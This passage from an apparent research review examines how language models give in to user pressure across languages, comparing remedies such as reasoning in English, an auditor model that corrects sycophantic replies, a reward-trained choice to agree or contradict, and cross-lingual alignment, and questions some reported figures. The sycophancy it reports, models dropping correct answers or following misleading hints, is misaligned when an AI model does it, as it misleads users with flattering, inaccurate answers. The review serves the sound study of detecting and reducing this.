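In the last column, the reasoning seems to matter more than the use of English. Reasoning in English beat step-by-step reasoning by at most 3.5 points, and for Llama on Global MMLU it was 5 points worse. Reasoning in English can also improve a model's knowledge, which is a separate benefit. Without pressure, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 79.5% to 87.8% on Global MMLU but lowered it slightly on TruthfulQA.

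The third-person prompt was a poor test of third-person framing. It included the sentence "Others have indicated that this answer may be incorrect" and asked the model to reconsider without explaining. This wording adds social pressure and discourages reasoning, which may be why Llama gave in more often. A fairer version would ask the model to judge a disagreement between two strangers.

These figures are averages over six languages, so they allow only rough conclusions about each one. Before the remedies, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct TruthfulQA answers in English and 10% in Japanese. With reasoning in English, its average over the six languages fell to 8.6%. Even if every remaining case was in English, the English rate must have dropped to 52% or less. The Japanese rate can't have fallen by more than 10 points, because it started at 10%. The remedy could have done nothing in one of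 the languages, and the average alone would not reveal it.

Pokharel and Agrawal also break down the gains by how the model behaved before the remedy, but these figures are hard to interpret. They include a fall of 19 points in cases where the model had already kept its correct answer, although there should have been nothing to reduce in those cases. A remedy can also stop a model from correcting a real mistake under pressure, so a full assessment would count how often this happens.

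Other evidence supports telling a model to reason step by step, but not telling it which language to use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, tested 1,000 combinations of instructions on three small open models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Step-by-step instructions were associated with higher accuracy and more consistent answers across languages. Instructions about which language to use were associated with lower accuracy, partly because switching languages distorted the meaning. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and moral judgment, and did not include a user pushing for a wrong answer.

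*Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent* (Pucci and Ranaldi, 2025) describes an auditor, a second system that reads the dialogue, reasons about whether the model is giving in to the user, and corrects the final answer. Pucci and Ranaldi report that it reduced unwarranted agreement across several languages. Developers can also use its reasoning as training material. But an auditor is a kind of judge model, and in the government tests, judge models made more errors in some languages than in others. Developers would need to check its accuracy in each language, including how often it wrongly corrects a reply that was merely polite.

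### Training a model to choose when to agree

Ranaldi and Pucci changed the model itself. Before replying, their model chooses between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. In simplified form, the training reward is

R = ηA − αC − βK − γS

where A is 1 for a correct answer, C is the number of clarifying questions, and K is the number of times the model contradicts a user who gave no misleading cue. S is 1 if the model agrees with a misleading cue. The other letters set how much each term counts. The penalty on K matters because a model could otherwise avoid sycophancy by contradicting everyone. A second component learns to choose suitable settings from the conversation.

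English training carried over well to other languages. On the multilingual exam questions, the share of answers that followed a misleading hint fell from 59% to 15% for Llama 3 8B, 54% to 12% for Qwen3 8B and 59% to 13% for Gemma 3 12B. On the English questions, the share fell from 44% to 12%, 41% to 8% and 50% to 9%, respectively. Llama's accuracy on English questions with misleading hints also rose from 44.8% to 64.5%, so the training did not just make it reject whatever the user said.

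In a further experiment, Ranaldi and Pucci used other languages to train the component that chooses the settings. They asked Llama the same questions in English and a second language, and recorded how often it chose the same action in both and how often it was sycophantic.

| Languages compared | Same action, before and after | Sycophantic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English and Italian | 34% → 88% | 78% → 12% |
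| English and Spanish | 31% → 85% | 82% → 15% |
| English and Chinese | 22% → 79% | 85% → 18% |
| English and Swahili | 15% → 68% | 91% → 24% |

The training reduced sycophancy by 66 or 67 points whichever language was paired with English. The Swahili pair still had a higher rate than the Italian pair, by 12 points compared with 13 before training.

The direction of this improvement is more trustworthy than its exact size. A fall from 50% to 9% would require training to fix at least 82% of the originally sycophantic answers, but Ranaldi and Pucci report that it fixed an average of 29.8% for Gemma. Both figures can't be right if they describe the same answers, measured in the same way.

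Ranaldi and Pucci also found that remedies based only on instructions did not help in their multilingual tests, whereas reasoning prompts worked well for Pokharel and Agrawal. The results may differ because the studies put different kinds of pressure on the model. Ranaldi and Pucci gave it a specific wrong answer to follow, while Pokharel and Agrawal only told it to reconsider. Reasoning might help a model recover its own answer, but it might also help the model justify one supplied by the user.

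### Making other languages match English

Another approach is to train a model to behave consistently across languages. *MPO* (2025) does this with the reward gap, a measure of how strongly a model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one. Training brings the gap in other languages closer to the gap in the model's dominant language, usually English. This made Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 safer across languages without reducing their general usefulness.

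The method makes sense for refusals if the model is safest in English. The researchers argue that safety rules should apply to users everywhere, so copying the dominant language's standard is reasonable. They tested only safety training and describe differences in cultural values as a harder problem for later work.

English may be the wrong standard for sycophancy. Qwen 2.5 7B resisted pressure far better in Japanese than in English, so training it to behave in Japanese as it does in English would make it more sycophantic. Developers would need to measure true sycophancy in each language first, then train towards the correct answer or towards the language where the model best resists pressure.
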